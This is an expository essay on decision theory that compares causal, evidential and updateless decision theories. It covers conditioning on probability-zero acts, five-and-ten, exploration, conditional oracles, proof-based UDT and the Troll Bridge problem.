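Some of the apparent disagreement between CDT and EDT disappears for agents who know themselves well. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski proves that the two theories allow the same choices for an agent who knows the probability with which she will take each act, who gives every act at least a small probability, and whose acts depend only on those probabilities and chance. Her act gives her no new evidence about its causes, so conditioning on it gives the same answer as intervening on it. Both theories lead her to take two boxes against a realistic, imperfect predictor and to defect against a copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Demski concluded that updateless reasoning, among other methods, should handle these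 problems, and that no special kind of counterfactual is needed.

The theorem doesn't show that updateless EDT and updateless CDT are the same theory. It applies to agents who choose among acts and already know their probabilities of taking each one. Demski notes that it would fail if they chose those probabilities directly, and an agent who chooses a policy does choose them directly. A commenter under *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argued that the two updateless theories do coincide for an agent who has access to her internal states just before she decides, because known causes can't produce misleading correlations. Demski found this plausible but not obvious. The argument also seems to assume that she updates on those states. An updateless agent doesn't update, so the states would have to be inputs to her policy, as the urge is.

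The commenter had also offered a case meant to show EDT failing. An agent can attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with even odds. She can first do a calculation that lowers her payoff by 10 and will move the chance of success to 1% or 99%. Calculating first is worth 34.5, and attempting the mission without calculating is worth −450. The commenter feared that an evidential agent would take the attempt as a sign that she had done the calculation and got 99%, and so would value attempting it without calculating at 89. Demski replied that she knows she hasn't done the calculation, and conditions on that. An agent who compares whole policies doesn't need this reply, because the policy "attempt it without calculating" already specifies that no calculation took place. The commenter came to see the example mainly as a sign of how badly designed an agent must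 be before the two theories differ.

Demski later became much less confident in the view behind his theorem. He had been ready to say that an agent has no good basis for causal beliefs she could never learn by experimenting. XOR blackmail changed his mind, for two reasons. His framework can't represent the problem, and it seems clear that paying doesn't remove termites, even though no evidential agent would learn this from her own letters and payments. He still couldn't explain where that causal knowledge comes from, and he wasn't sure whether to trust it.

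## Policies the agent is certain not to adopt

Demski's theorem that CDT and EDT allow the same choices covers only agents who give every act at least a small probability. Updateless EDT needs a similar assumption about policies. In V(π), the weight of each world is

P(w | π) = P(w and π) / P(π)

If the prior gives π probability zero, the numerator and denominator of this fraction are both zero. Zero divided by zero is undefined, because 0 × x = 0 for every x.

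Suppose the woman with the umbrella is certain that she carries it every morning. That policy has a value of −2. V is undefined for the other three policies, including the best one, carrying the umbrella only under a dark sky, which is worth −1.4 to anyone who follows it. Choosing the policy with the highest V therefore leaves her only one candidate. She would likewise stick to any other policy she was certain of, even the worst, carrying the umbrella only under a clear sky. Experience can't correct this, because updating never raises a probability from zero, and she doesn't update the prior anyway.

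Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, points out that perfect rationality alone can cause this trouble. He considers an agent who must do A or B, where A has the higher conditional expected utility. If she is perfectly rational, the probability that she does B is zero, so the conditional expected utility of B, which she was supposed to compare with A's, is undefined.

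The obvious reply is that real people are imperfect and always have some chance of choosing B by mistake. Pruss isn't entirely satisfied with this reply. Someone offered a choice between a donut and a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture, yet her choice of the donut seems rational. He also thinks we need perfectly rational agents to make sense of Good's theorem, which is usually read as the claim that, under certain independence conditions, a perfectly rational agent expects to do at least as well with more information as with less. This is false of imperfect agents. For example, a patient who would panic at a test result and refuse treatment may do better not to see it. Pruss thinks the theorem could probably be extended to a limiting case of agents who make fewer and fewer mistakes, but he would prefer not to need the extension.

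### Five and ten

The simplest example is called the five-and-ten problem. An agent sees a $5 bill and a $10 bill and may take one of them. Suppose she is certain that she will take the five. Taking the ten then has probability zero, so her estimate of its value can be anything. If she happens to put it at $0, she takes the five, as she expected. Everything she can check turns out to be right, since she correctly predicted her act and its result. (Programs that decide by searching for proofs have their own version, because a false supposition implies anything.)

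Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that this outcome is extremely unstable. Suppose the agent gives taking the ten a probability of one in a billion. The probability that she takes it and gains $10 is also one in a billion, so the probability of gaining $10 given that she takes it is 1. Taking the ten is therefore worth exactly $10, and she takes it. She ends up with the five only if she is completely certain that she won't take the ten.

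### When the probability is small but not zero

A little doubt is enough in the five-and-ten problem because the worlds where she takes the ten are otherwise the same. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where the worlds differ in another way. An agent is almost certain to take the worse of two acts, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it.

Suppose the agent is a robot choosing between the two bills. A cosmic ray has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. A hit always makes it take the ten and does damage that costs $20 to repair, and nothing else would make it take the ten. The conditional expected values are:

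- take the five: $5
- take the ten: $10 − $20 = −$10

The robot therefore takes the five. These figures are correct conditional expectations, because the robot is damaged in every world where it takes the ten. But if it took the ten as a result of its own deliberation, it would gain $10 and need no repair. Making the rays rarer doesn't help, since their probability cancels in the division. Taking the ten has a conditional expected value of −$10 whether the chance of a hit is one in a million or one in a trillion.

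Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the real problem is the information that conditioning on an act brings in, rather than the undefined values. This information is about what could cause the agent to do the act, which is irrelevant to whether the agent should do it.

Rating whole policies from the prior doesn't remove this information. Suppose the woman with the umbrella is almost certain to carry it every morning, and would adopt the better policy only if she had a fever, which lowers her utility by 5. The better policy then has a value of −1.4 − 5 = −6.4, so she keeps carrying the umbrella every morning, which has a value of −2. The fever affects how she decides, as the lesion did in the harder version of the smoking problem, so no input to her policy accounts for the correlation.

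### Adding noise

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each act now and then at random. Suppose the robot also takes the ten by a harmless slip with probability s, and let q be the probability of a hit. If both are small, the probability that the robot is damaged, given that it takes the ten, is about q/(q + s). The ten is therefore worth about $10 − $20 × q/(q + s):

| Harmless slips compared with hits | Chance of damage, given the ten | Value of the ten |
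|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | −$10 |
| equally common | 50% | $0 |
| three times as common | 25% | $5 |
| ten times as common | 9% | $8.18 |

The robot takes the ten if harmless slips are more than three times as common as hits.

An agent who explores sometimes does things she knows to be foolish. A theorist can avoid this by only imagining the noise. He calculates the conditional expectations with a little noise and takes their limit as the noise shrinks to zero. But the limit depends on how the noise shrinks. If hits and slips become rarer together and stay equally common, the ten is worth $0 in the limit. If hits become rarer much faster than slips, it is worth $10.

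Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem sometimes does the opposite of what she intends, on the roll of a die, and the predictor always knows her intention. Her choice then depends on whether the predictor can also foresee the roll. If it can, the million is there whenever she takes one box. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so she takes one.

Now suppose the predictor can't foresee the die. If she normally takes both boxes, the opaque box is always empty. When the die makes her take one box she gets nothing, so she goes on taking both. If she normally takes one box, the opaque box is always full. When the die makes her take both she gets $1,001,000, so she switches to taking both. Either way she ends up taking both boxes, however rarely she rolls the die, because noise that is independent of the forecast makes the conditional expectations agree with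 the causal ones.

An updateless agent who explores by randomly changing her policy also has to choose when the change happens. In transparent Newcomb, it could happen before the predictor examines her, so that the predictor reads the policy she will really follow, or it could happen afterwards. If it happens before, and there are no other errors, a policy of taking only the full box is worth $1,000,000 and a policy of taking both boxes is worth $1,000. If it happens afterwards, an agent who normally takes only the full box gets $1,000 more by taking both. To choose the right timing, she has to know already which connections with her policy matter.

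Policies also take a long time to explore in practice. Two acts and twenty observations allow about a million policies, so an agent who explores 1% of the time by picking a policy at random would try any particular one about once in 105 million choices.

An agent who learns from her experiments can also be misled if others respond to them. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions a troll who punishes exploration. Suppose crossing a bridge has a utility of 10 for an agent, but the troll wrecks the bridge whenever she crosses only as an experiment, giving her a utility of −100. If all her crossings so far were experiments, she will estimate the value of crossing at −100 and never cross deliberately, although it would be safe. The post treats this version as merely an unfair problem and focuses more on agents who reason logically about the troll.

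### Doing what one is sure not to do

Another remedy is to require the agent to do anything she is certain she will not do. If she is certain that she will take the five, the rule makes her take the ten, so an accurate prior can never assign probability 1 to her taking the five. A commenter under Taylor's post described this as blackmailing the agent's model of the world, which can stay accurate only by never ruling out an act.

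The reply in the same discussion was that the rule leads to a version of the liar paradox. Suppose an agent takes the ten if and only if the probability that she takes it is exactly zero. If the probability is zero, she takes it, so the probability should have been one. If it is above zero, she doesn't take it, so it should have been zero. No probability is accurate, so no device can answer such questions correctly.

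A weaker form of the rule avoids the paradox by requiring the agent to do something else whenever she is more than, say, 99% sure that she will do a certain act. If her forecasts of her own choices are accurate, they will settle at about 99% for taking the $10, and she will take the $5 about once in a hundred choices. She loses five cents per choice on average, which is tolerable. In Pruss's example, the same rule would make her choose the year of torture once in a hundred times.

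The rule does much more harm in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. An agent who sees a full box is certain that she will take only that box, so the rule requires her to take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. *CDT=EDT=UDT* calls this "a really weird reason to 2-box", since the rule doesn't depend on what the boxes are worth.

An updateless agent can avoid this by applying the rule to policies. She evaluates them from a prior that doesn't include what she sees, so she needn't be certain what she would do with a full box.

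### Taking conditional probability as basic

Some philosophers deny that conditional probability is defined as a ratio of ordinary probabilities. Karl Popper proposed axioms that treat P(A | B) as basic and ordinary probabilities as a special case. The agent can then give "she takes the ten" probability zero and still assign a probability to everything else on the supposition that she takes it.

Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the fraction isn't even an adequate analysis of conditional probability. He proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many trouble spots, which are genuine possibilities that get probability zero, an infinitely small probability, only a vague one, or none at all. For example, a dart that lands at random on a board has probability zero of hitting any particular point. If it hits a certain point in the left half, it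 has surely landed in the left half, but the fraction for that conditional probability is undefined.

If the agent considers only finitely many worlds, a Popper function amounts to an ordered list of probability distributions. To condition on B, she uses the first distribution on the list that gives B a positive probability. In the five-and-ten problem, the first distribution might make her certain to take the five, and the second describes what she would believe if she turned out to be wrong. If the second gives positive probability only to worlds where she takes the ten and gains $10, taking the ten is worth $10, so she takes it.

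But the axioms don't determine what goes into the second distribution. It could consist of worlds where a cosmic ray has struck her, in which case the ten is worth −$10, or of worlds where the ten is a forgery, in which case she gains nothing. Either list is coherent. The approach therefore gives the agent a value for every policy but no reason to trust the values of those she is certain not to adopt.

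Probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero can depend on the limit used to define them, a problem known before decision theorists took an interest in it. Suppose we choose a point at random on a globe and ask how likely it is to lie within 30 degrees of the equator, given that it lies on a certain great circle through the poles, an event of probability zero. The answer is 1/3 if we treat the circle as the limit of ever thinner ribbons of constant width, and 1/2 if we treat it as the limit of ever thinner wedges between lines of longitude, which narrow towards the poles. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews pitfalls of conditioning on events with probability zero and concludes that for the most part such probabilities are "more trouble than they are worth".

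### Conditional oracles

Taylor's own remedy aims to find the right values by reasoning alone, without exploring. A conditional oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can consult. It answers whether the chance that one program returns 1, given what another program returns, is above or below a threshold. The agent asks it whether she is more likely to win if she takes the ten or if she takes the five, and then takes the better bill. (In Taylor's version the ten counts as winning and the five as losing.)

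The agent's act depends on the oracle's answer, and the answer is about her act, so the oracle has to be right about something its own answer affects. Taylor draws the answers at random from a probability distribution and calls the distribution reflective if it gives accurate answers about programs that consult it. A reflective distribution alone doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent is certain to take the five, any answer about what happens if she takes the ten counts as accurate.

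Taylor therefore also requires a reflective distribution to be a limit of distributions that give every possible set of answers some probability. Under these distributions, the agent takes each bill at least occasionally, so the questions about both bills have definite answers. As one commenter put it, the oracle must be not only always right but also a limit of oracles that are slightly wrong.

Taylor proves that such a distribution exists for any finite collection of programs that always halt, and that it always makes the agent take the ten. In each nearby distribution, the agent's chance of winning is 1 given that it takes the ten and 0 given that it takes the five, so the accurate answer is the ten all along the sequence and therefore also in the limit. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only the equilibria that are limits of play in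 which everyone occasionally makes mistakes.

The condition works against beliefs that are wrong only at exactly zero, which doesn't help the robot. Even when the robot always decides on the five, the cosmic ray makes it take the ten with a probability of one in a million. As the imagined noise shrinks, the ray accounts for nearly all the worlds where the robot takes the ten, so the oracle can answer "the five" and be right about itself. If the robot always decides on the ten, the oracle can just as correctly answer "the ten", so the construction allows both.

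Agents who act in sequence have a more surprising problem. Taylor's basic agent has only two acts, so she builds an agent with three acts out of two parts. The first part either takes the first act or passes control to the second part, which chooses between the other two. Suppose the acts are worth 0, 1/2 and 1, in that order. The best result is for the first part to pass control and the second to choose the act worth 1.

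A comment under the post points out that the parts can get stuck at 1/2. Suppose the second part would choose 1 with a tiny probability ε, and in nine out of ten of these cases the first part takes 0 instead of passing control. Given that the second part would choose 1, the expected utility is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. This is less than 1/2, so the second part chooses 1/2. The calculation is the same for every ε, so it holds in the limit, where the first part always passes control. The comment calls this an irrational threat that matters even though it has probability zero.

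The comment suggests fixing the problem with an oracle whose answers can have more than two values, so that the agent can choose among all three acts at once. Updateless EDT has the same effect because it rates whole policies. The policy "pass control, then choose 1" is worth 1 in every world where the agent follows it, however the noise is distributed. But the comment describes the problem as serious for games in which several players share a payoff, because no one there chooses for all of them.

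### A learning agent in transparent Newcomb

An agent explores to learn what each act leads to. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, it can't learn this about the act that matters most, taking both boxes when the large one is full. In Demski's repeated version of the game, the agent estimates the value of each act with a logical inductor and explores pseudorandomly, following a calculation whose results look random but which the predictor can also carry out.

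Traders in the inductor's market can bet on how good it would be to take both boxes. The predictor ensures that the agent never does so when the box is full, so no trader loses money by being wrong about that case. The price therefore depends on which traders started with the most money.

Demski can therefore get either result by choosing the initial traders. If he includes a rich trader who bets that taking both boxes would be a catastrophe, the agent takes the full box alone. If the rich trader bets that taking both would be wonderful, the agent takes both whenever it isn't exploring. Suppose that on 1% of rounds the agent does the opposite of its usual act on seeing a full box, that it always takes both when the large box is empty, and that the payoffs are $1,000 and $1,000,000 as before. The average winnings per round are then:

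- first agent: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- second agent: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

The second agent sees a full box on just 1% of rounds and takes only that box each time. It never discovers its mistake, however long it plays.

The inductor learns what its own program returns when the input is a full box, but the agent in Demski's example doesn't use these observation counterfactuals to estimate the value of taking both boxes.

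### Whether causal theories do better

The causal formula uses P(o | do(a)), which doesn't require dividing by the probability of a. If the robot supposes an intervention that makes it take the ten, the chance of a cosmic ray stays at one in a million, so taking the ten is worth $10 minus two thousandths of a cent. A causal robot with the right causal model therefore takes the ten.

This is an argument for CDT. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had published a post defending EDT that didn't mention it. In *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible*, Christiano (2018) acknowledges the omission and calls the argument important. Taylor's conditional oracles began as a comment on the earlier post, and they answer the objection in the plain five-and-ten problem by supplying the missing values.

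An evidential agent can also ask how the causal agent knows what would follow from an act nobody takes. Experience corrects beliefs about acts an agent keeps taking. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, proposes that an agent's suppositions about her acts should never be wrong in a way someone could systematically correct. He illustrates this with a game of matching pennies in which the other player sees the agent's move first and always wins.

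A causal agent may believe that whichever side she plays, the other side would have won her 1. She ends up playing whichever side she least expects to play. She values each side at 1/2, so she would play even if she could decline and receive 1/4, but she gets 0 every time. Demski's principle rules out her beliefs, because anyone who watched a few rounds could correct her estimate from 1/2 to 0.

He adds what he calls a major caveat, that the principle does not apply to acts the agent never takes. A Dutch book can also show that beliefs are defective. It is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together are sure to lose her money. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski describes a Dutch book against a causal agent whose estimates differ from the conditional expectations, but the loss is proportional to the probability of the act. If the two differ by $10 and she takes the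 act once in a million times, the loss is on the order of a thousandth of a cent. If she never takes the act, she loses nothing.

So a causal agent can believe that the ten is a forgery, take the five every time, and never find out that the ten is real. She still has one advantage over the evidential robot, which takes the five even though all its probabilities are correct. She takes the five only if she has a false belief about what taking the ten would cause.

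Because of this gap, causal and evidential agents can also keep acting differently however much they learn. Demski notes that in XOR blackmail the causal agent refuses to pay and the evidential agent pays. Each correctly forecasts the utility of what it does, and they disagree only about the act they don't take. Taylor requires evidential estimates to be limits of the estimates of agents who explore. One could require the same of causal estimates, but Demski says that nobody has given a reason to.

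Some designs for learning agents use the conditional expectation only where it is reliable. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* discusses asymptotic decision theory, in which an agent learns which model of its place in the world to use. Putting an act into such a model can give a worse forecast than conditioning on having taken the act. According to the post, though, the conditional forecast may be nonsense for acts the agent almost certainly doesn't take.

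### Whether an agent can be certain of her choice

One can also deny that the problem arises. *CDT=EDT=UDT* mentions the argument that nobody knows enough about herself to rule out an act completely before she has decided. If that is right, every act she is still considering has a positive probability, and the fractions are all defined.

Pruss's donut example is a problem for this argument, since most people could rule out the torture before thinking about it. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the agent has a positive probability of doing the act, which the robot already had. The conditional value of taking the ten will be about right if she might take it because she hasn't finished adding up, but not if she would take it only because something had gone wrong with her.

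The argument suits updateless EDT better than ordinary EDT. An ordinary evidential agent grows more certain of her choice as she deliberates, so the probability of the act she is about to reject shrinks while she is still using it to calculate. An updateless agent judges from a fixed prior, so if her policy is uncertain under that prior, it remains so after she has worked out the answer.

To compare policies, the agent needs a prior that is uncertain about the result of her own calculation, so the prior must leave out something about her. If she is a program, a prior that included her code, her utilities and everything that follows from them would give probability 1 to the policy she eventually adopts and probability zero to every other policy. With a prior that leaves some of this out, she rates the policies she rejects using worlds where her program returns something that it does not in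 fact return.

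## Is updateless decision theory conditioning on a logical fact?

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) also starts by supposing that the agent's program returns a particular output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an AI's decision algorithm S can read its own source code. For each output Y that S could return on its input X, S works out what follows if it returns Y.

### Dai's formulation

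Some consequences of choosing Y follow by plain computation. Any program that calls S as a subroutine on the input X will receive Y, and someone who knows the program can trace what it does next. Dai also counts what he calls logical consequences. A program might never call S, but call another subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that gives only the first bit of S's output. The choice of Y also determines what these subroutines return. A predictor with a good model of the agent is such a program.

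The universe is one of the programs that run S, but the agent may not know which. The agent's designers therefore give it a list of programs and a utility function over the ways they might all run. For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over these ways, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility under P_Y.

The agent's mathematical intuition supplies the distribution P_Y, which covers only uncertainty about mathematics. Uncertainty about which program is the real universe goes into the utility function as a weight on each program.

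Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that runs once for each face of the coin, and each run has weight one half. One run calls S, and the other calls the predictor's function. The agent is uncertain only about how closely that function agrees with S, and it pays if paying makes the function sufficiently more likely to return "pays".

Dai names two open problems: how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He calls the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. He wanted the theory to work even if every mathematical structure exists physically, which would require a fully general solution to both problems.

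Third, Dai doesn't specify how the supposition "S returns Y" produces the distribution P_Y. The notation has Y as a subscript, where a conditional probability would have it behind a bar. This gap is no worse than EDT taking its prior for granted or CDT its causal probabilities, but whether UDT is the same theory as updateless EDT depends on how one fills it.

### Three ways to work out what follows

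A prisoner's dilemma from Soares and Fallenstein helps to compare the possible answers. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent runs the algorithm A(), and the opponent runs the same algorithm translated into another programming language.

One answer is that the agent treats "A() = cooperate" as an event and conditions on it. Suppose it is 90% sure that the opponent's program is a translation of its own, and thinks that otherwise the opponent is equally likely to make the same choice or the other one. Whichever action the agent conditions on, the probability that the opponent chooses the same action is then 95%. Cooperating has expected utility 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and defecting has 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1, so the agent cooperates.

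Another answer is provable implication, where the agent looks for a proof of a statement such as "if A() = cooperate, then the payoff is 2". If it can prove that the two programs always give the same output, it can prove that cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. Without that proof it has no payoffs to compare, even if it is 90% sure that the outputs are the same.

The remaining answer is a logical counterfactual. The agent supposes that A() returns "cooperate", whether or not it does, changes everything that depends on this, and leaves other facts alone. Soares and Fallenstein describe a graphical version, modelled on Pearl's causal diagrams, in which one node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm. The agent sets the node to each policy in turn, follows the arrows to work out the effects, and returns the policy with the highest expected utility. If arrows lead from the node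 to both players, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. If the diagram's designer missed that the opponent runs a translation of the agent's program, the opponent in the diagram cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also relies on logical counterfactuals.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody knows how to draw these diagrams from a detailed description of the world. Doing so would require picking out algorithms from the hardware that runs them, and recognising an algorithm even when it is written in a different language or disguised. Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough. An opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise has to be drawn with one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of chance. Cooperating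 is then worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. An opponent with only a rough model of the agent is even harder to draw.

### Choosing by proof

Provable implication is the easiest of these answers to state exactly. Soares and Fallenstein call the resulting procedure proof-based UDT. It uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers in which one can also make statements about programs. The environment is a program E() that computes an outcome and contains the agent's algorithm somewhere inside it. The procedure is:

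1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and list the policies in any order.
2. Take the best outcome o. For each policy π in turn, check whether PA proves "if A() = π, then E() = o".
3. Return the first policy that has such a proof.
4. If no policy has one, move to the next outcome and repeat. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

Nobody has to tell the procedure where the agent's copies are, because any proof that a policy leads to an outcome has to identify them. Having to mark the copies was the difficulty with Garrabrant's idea of conditioning on what every copy does. But the procedure must know whether a proof exists, and no ordinary program can always determine that. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best policy, not a program to run. A more serious limitation is that the procedure ignores every policy whose outcome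 PA can't prove. PA may be unable to prove an outcome when chance plays a part, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what the procedure will return.

Their worked example is retro blackmail, a variant of their computer-virus case, in which a researcher releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. In the retro version, the researcher predicts this from a copy of the agent's original source code. After the researcher obtains the copy, but before the researcher decides, the agent can modify itself so that it will refuse to pay.

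A causal agent passes up the chance to commit to refusing, because the researcher is reasoning about what the copied code would do, and nothing the agent does now can causally affect that. If the agent is sure that the copied code would not commit itself, it expects to face the virus anyway, and committing to refuse would increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein say it might pay $49 million to avoid being modified. A causal agent that chooses whole policies does no better here, because the researcher's copy is still causally separate from it.

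The proof-based UDT analysis of this case drops the option to self-modify. The outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The procedure starts with the outcome 0 and the policy Pay. If A() = Pay, the researcher foresees payment and releases the virus, so the agent loses $100 million and there is no proof that it loses nothing. The procedure then tries the outcome 0 with Refuse. If A() = Refuse, the researcher's copy of the algorithm also returns Refuse, so the researcher doesn't release the virus. PA can prove this, so the procedure returns Refuse without considering the worse outcomes.

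Updateless EDT gives the same result. Conditional on A() = Refuse, a perfect forecaster has foreseen the refusal, so refusing is worth $0, compared with −$100 million for paying.

Being able to prove what others will do can also be a handicap. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an agent running proof-based UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is very good at prediction, and writes 9. The agent can simulate the human, so it can prove that writing 1 earns $1 and that any higher number earns nothing. It writes 1, and the human gets $9.

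### When the premise is false

The weakness of provable implication is that a false premise implies everything, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose the procedure evaluates a program, "const Low", that always returns Low. The policies High, Med and Low have outcomes 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it can also prove "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If Med comes before High on the list, the procedure picks Med as the best policy, although Med would yield only 2.

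As long as PA proves only truths, a procedure that evaluates itself never returns a policy because of a proof that it doesn't return that policy. (A program can contain a full description of its own code, so it can evaluate itself.) Suppose the procedure found a proof that it doesn't return π, and used that proof to show that π leads to the best outcome. It would then return π, so PA would have proved something false. Whatever policy the procedure does return has the outcome that PA proved for it, and no policy has a provably better one. Soares and Fallenstein credit the argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

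So the procedure works for an agent that runs it, but it can't be used to judge the choices of other programs. That may be enough if a decision theory only has to guide its own user. But people also want to say that const Low chose badly and would have done better with High, and proof-based UDT gives no meaning to "would have". Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether const Low is any more an agent than a rock with the word "Low" written on it.

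They also consider extending the procedure to problems that involve chance, most naturally by rating each policy by its expected utility conditional on the logical fact A() = π. This is updateless EDT conditioned on a mathematical statement, and they warn that it may bring back EDT's difficulties with acts of probability zero. They would rather know which laws of logic fail when an algorithm returns something other than what it returns, and how far those failures spread. A companion paper, Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, calls these logically impossible suppositions counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein consider neither of their attempts, one graphical and one proof-based, fully satisfactory.

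### Reasons to think the theories are the same

The post *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* distinguishes UDT with conditionals from UDT with logical counterfactuals. The claim that UDT is conditioning on a logical fact means that the version with conditionals is sufficient.

Updateless decision theory has much in common with updateless evidential decision theory, which supports reading it as conditioning on a logical fact. Both theories use a prior that is never updated and, at least since Dai's 2010 revision of updateless decision theory, both evaluate complete assignments of acts to observations. In both, the agent treats a predictor's forecast as correlated with its own output, although its output doesn't cause the forecast. They also agree on the standard cases. Under both theories, the agent pays in counterfactual mugging, takes only the full box in transparent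 Newcomb and, if termites are equally common under both policies, refuses to pay in XOR blackmail.

Conditioning on a logical fact improves on the version of updateless EDT that abstains when a lesion affects how people decide. A lesion could affect which program the agent runs, and so whether "I adopt the smoking policy" is true, but it can't affect whether "A() = the smoking policy" is true, because that depends only on what a particular program outputs. If the agent knows that it runs A, and its prior treats the output of A as independent of who has lesions, its chance of cancer is the same under every policy. With the figures used earlier, smoking on feeling the urge is then worth −4.5 and never smoking is worth −5, so the agent smokes, without needing a causal diagram.

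The improvement is available only to an agent that knows its own program. Dai makes a related point in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). UDT assumes that the agent has its source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so that it can treat correlations with other agents as well-defined mathematical problems. People don't have this information about themselves, and Dai asks how they should reason about such correlations.

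The independence also has to come from the prior. Conditioning alone does not prevent an agent from treating A() = π as evidence about another mathematical fact that its choice does not determine. Sam Eisenstat found a case in which an agent that reasons logically must do this, whatever probabilities it starts with.

### Troll Bridge

Demski presents Eisenstat's results in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and going round through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the purely logical version, this means that the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent (proves a contradiction). Hardly any mathematician thinks PA is inconsistent, so an agent that simply crossed would almost certainly be fine.

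The simplest agent to analyse comes from the puzzle's original write-up, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It crosses if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10", and otherwise it takes the stream. The argument that it never crosses goes as follows, and every step is one that PA itself can carry out:

1. Suppose the agent crosses. Suppose also that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
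2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives 10. So PA proves both that crossing gives −10 and that it gives 10. Together these proofs show that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But the agent does cross. Anyone can check this by following its search up to the proof that it found, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when PA is inconsistent, so the agent gets −10.

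This shows that if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then PA can prove the statement itself. So PA proves that crossing gives −10, and unless PA is inconsistent, the agent takes the stream.

In this version, Demski objects to the agent's reason for refusing to cross. He doesn't object to the refusal itself, because Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. He thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

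The version for an evidential agent is worse, because the agent makes a plain mistake. This agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, it doesn't cross. This rule of doing what one is sure not to do is often called the chicken rule. If neither probability is 0, the agent picks the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and doesn't cross if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

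Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The conditional expected utility of crossing, if defined, is then −10, which is less than the 0 from taking the stream. So the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Again, if the logic proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10, and by Löb's theorem the logic does prove it. The agent is therefore sure that crossing would give −10, and it takes the stream.

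The argument works for almost any payoffs. If the explosion reduced the agent's utility by only a millionth of a unit, crossing would be worthwhile for anyone who thought the bridge had more than about a one in ten million chance of holding. The agent still refuses, whatever probability it gives to having crossed for a bad reason, because conditional on crossing it is certain of the explosion.

Learning from experience doesn't help. Demski describes an agent that estimates the value of each act with a logical inductor and sometimes explores, while the troll punishes crossings the agent makes only to explore. The agent may cross for a long time, collecting 10 on each deliberate crossing, but eventually the inductor's estimates reflect the proof and the agent stops crossing.

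Troll Bridge resembles the case of the robot that takes the ten-dollar bill only when a cosmic ray hits it. Both agents rate an act by the worlds where something has gone wrong with them. The robot could avoid the problem with a prior that made harmless slips more common. In Troll Bridge the verdict follows from logic, so every prior that gives probability 1 to proved statements leads to it. Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistency in the agent's reasoning would cause both the crossing and the explosion, and the agent refuses to cross as if that could remove the inconsistency. Choosing policies instead of acts makes no difference, because the agent observes nothing before it acts, so its policy is just an act.

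### Is the refusal a mistake?

One commenter under Demski's post thought the reasoning sounded sane in plain English. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up, and I had better not cross.

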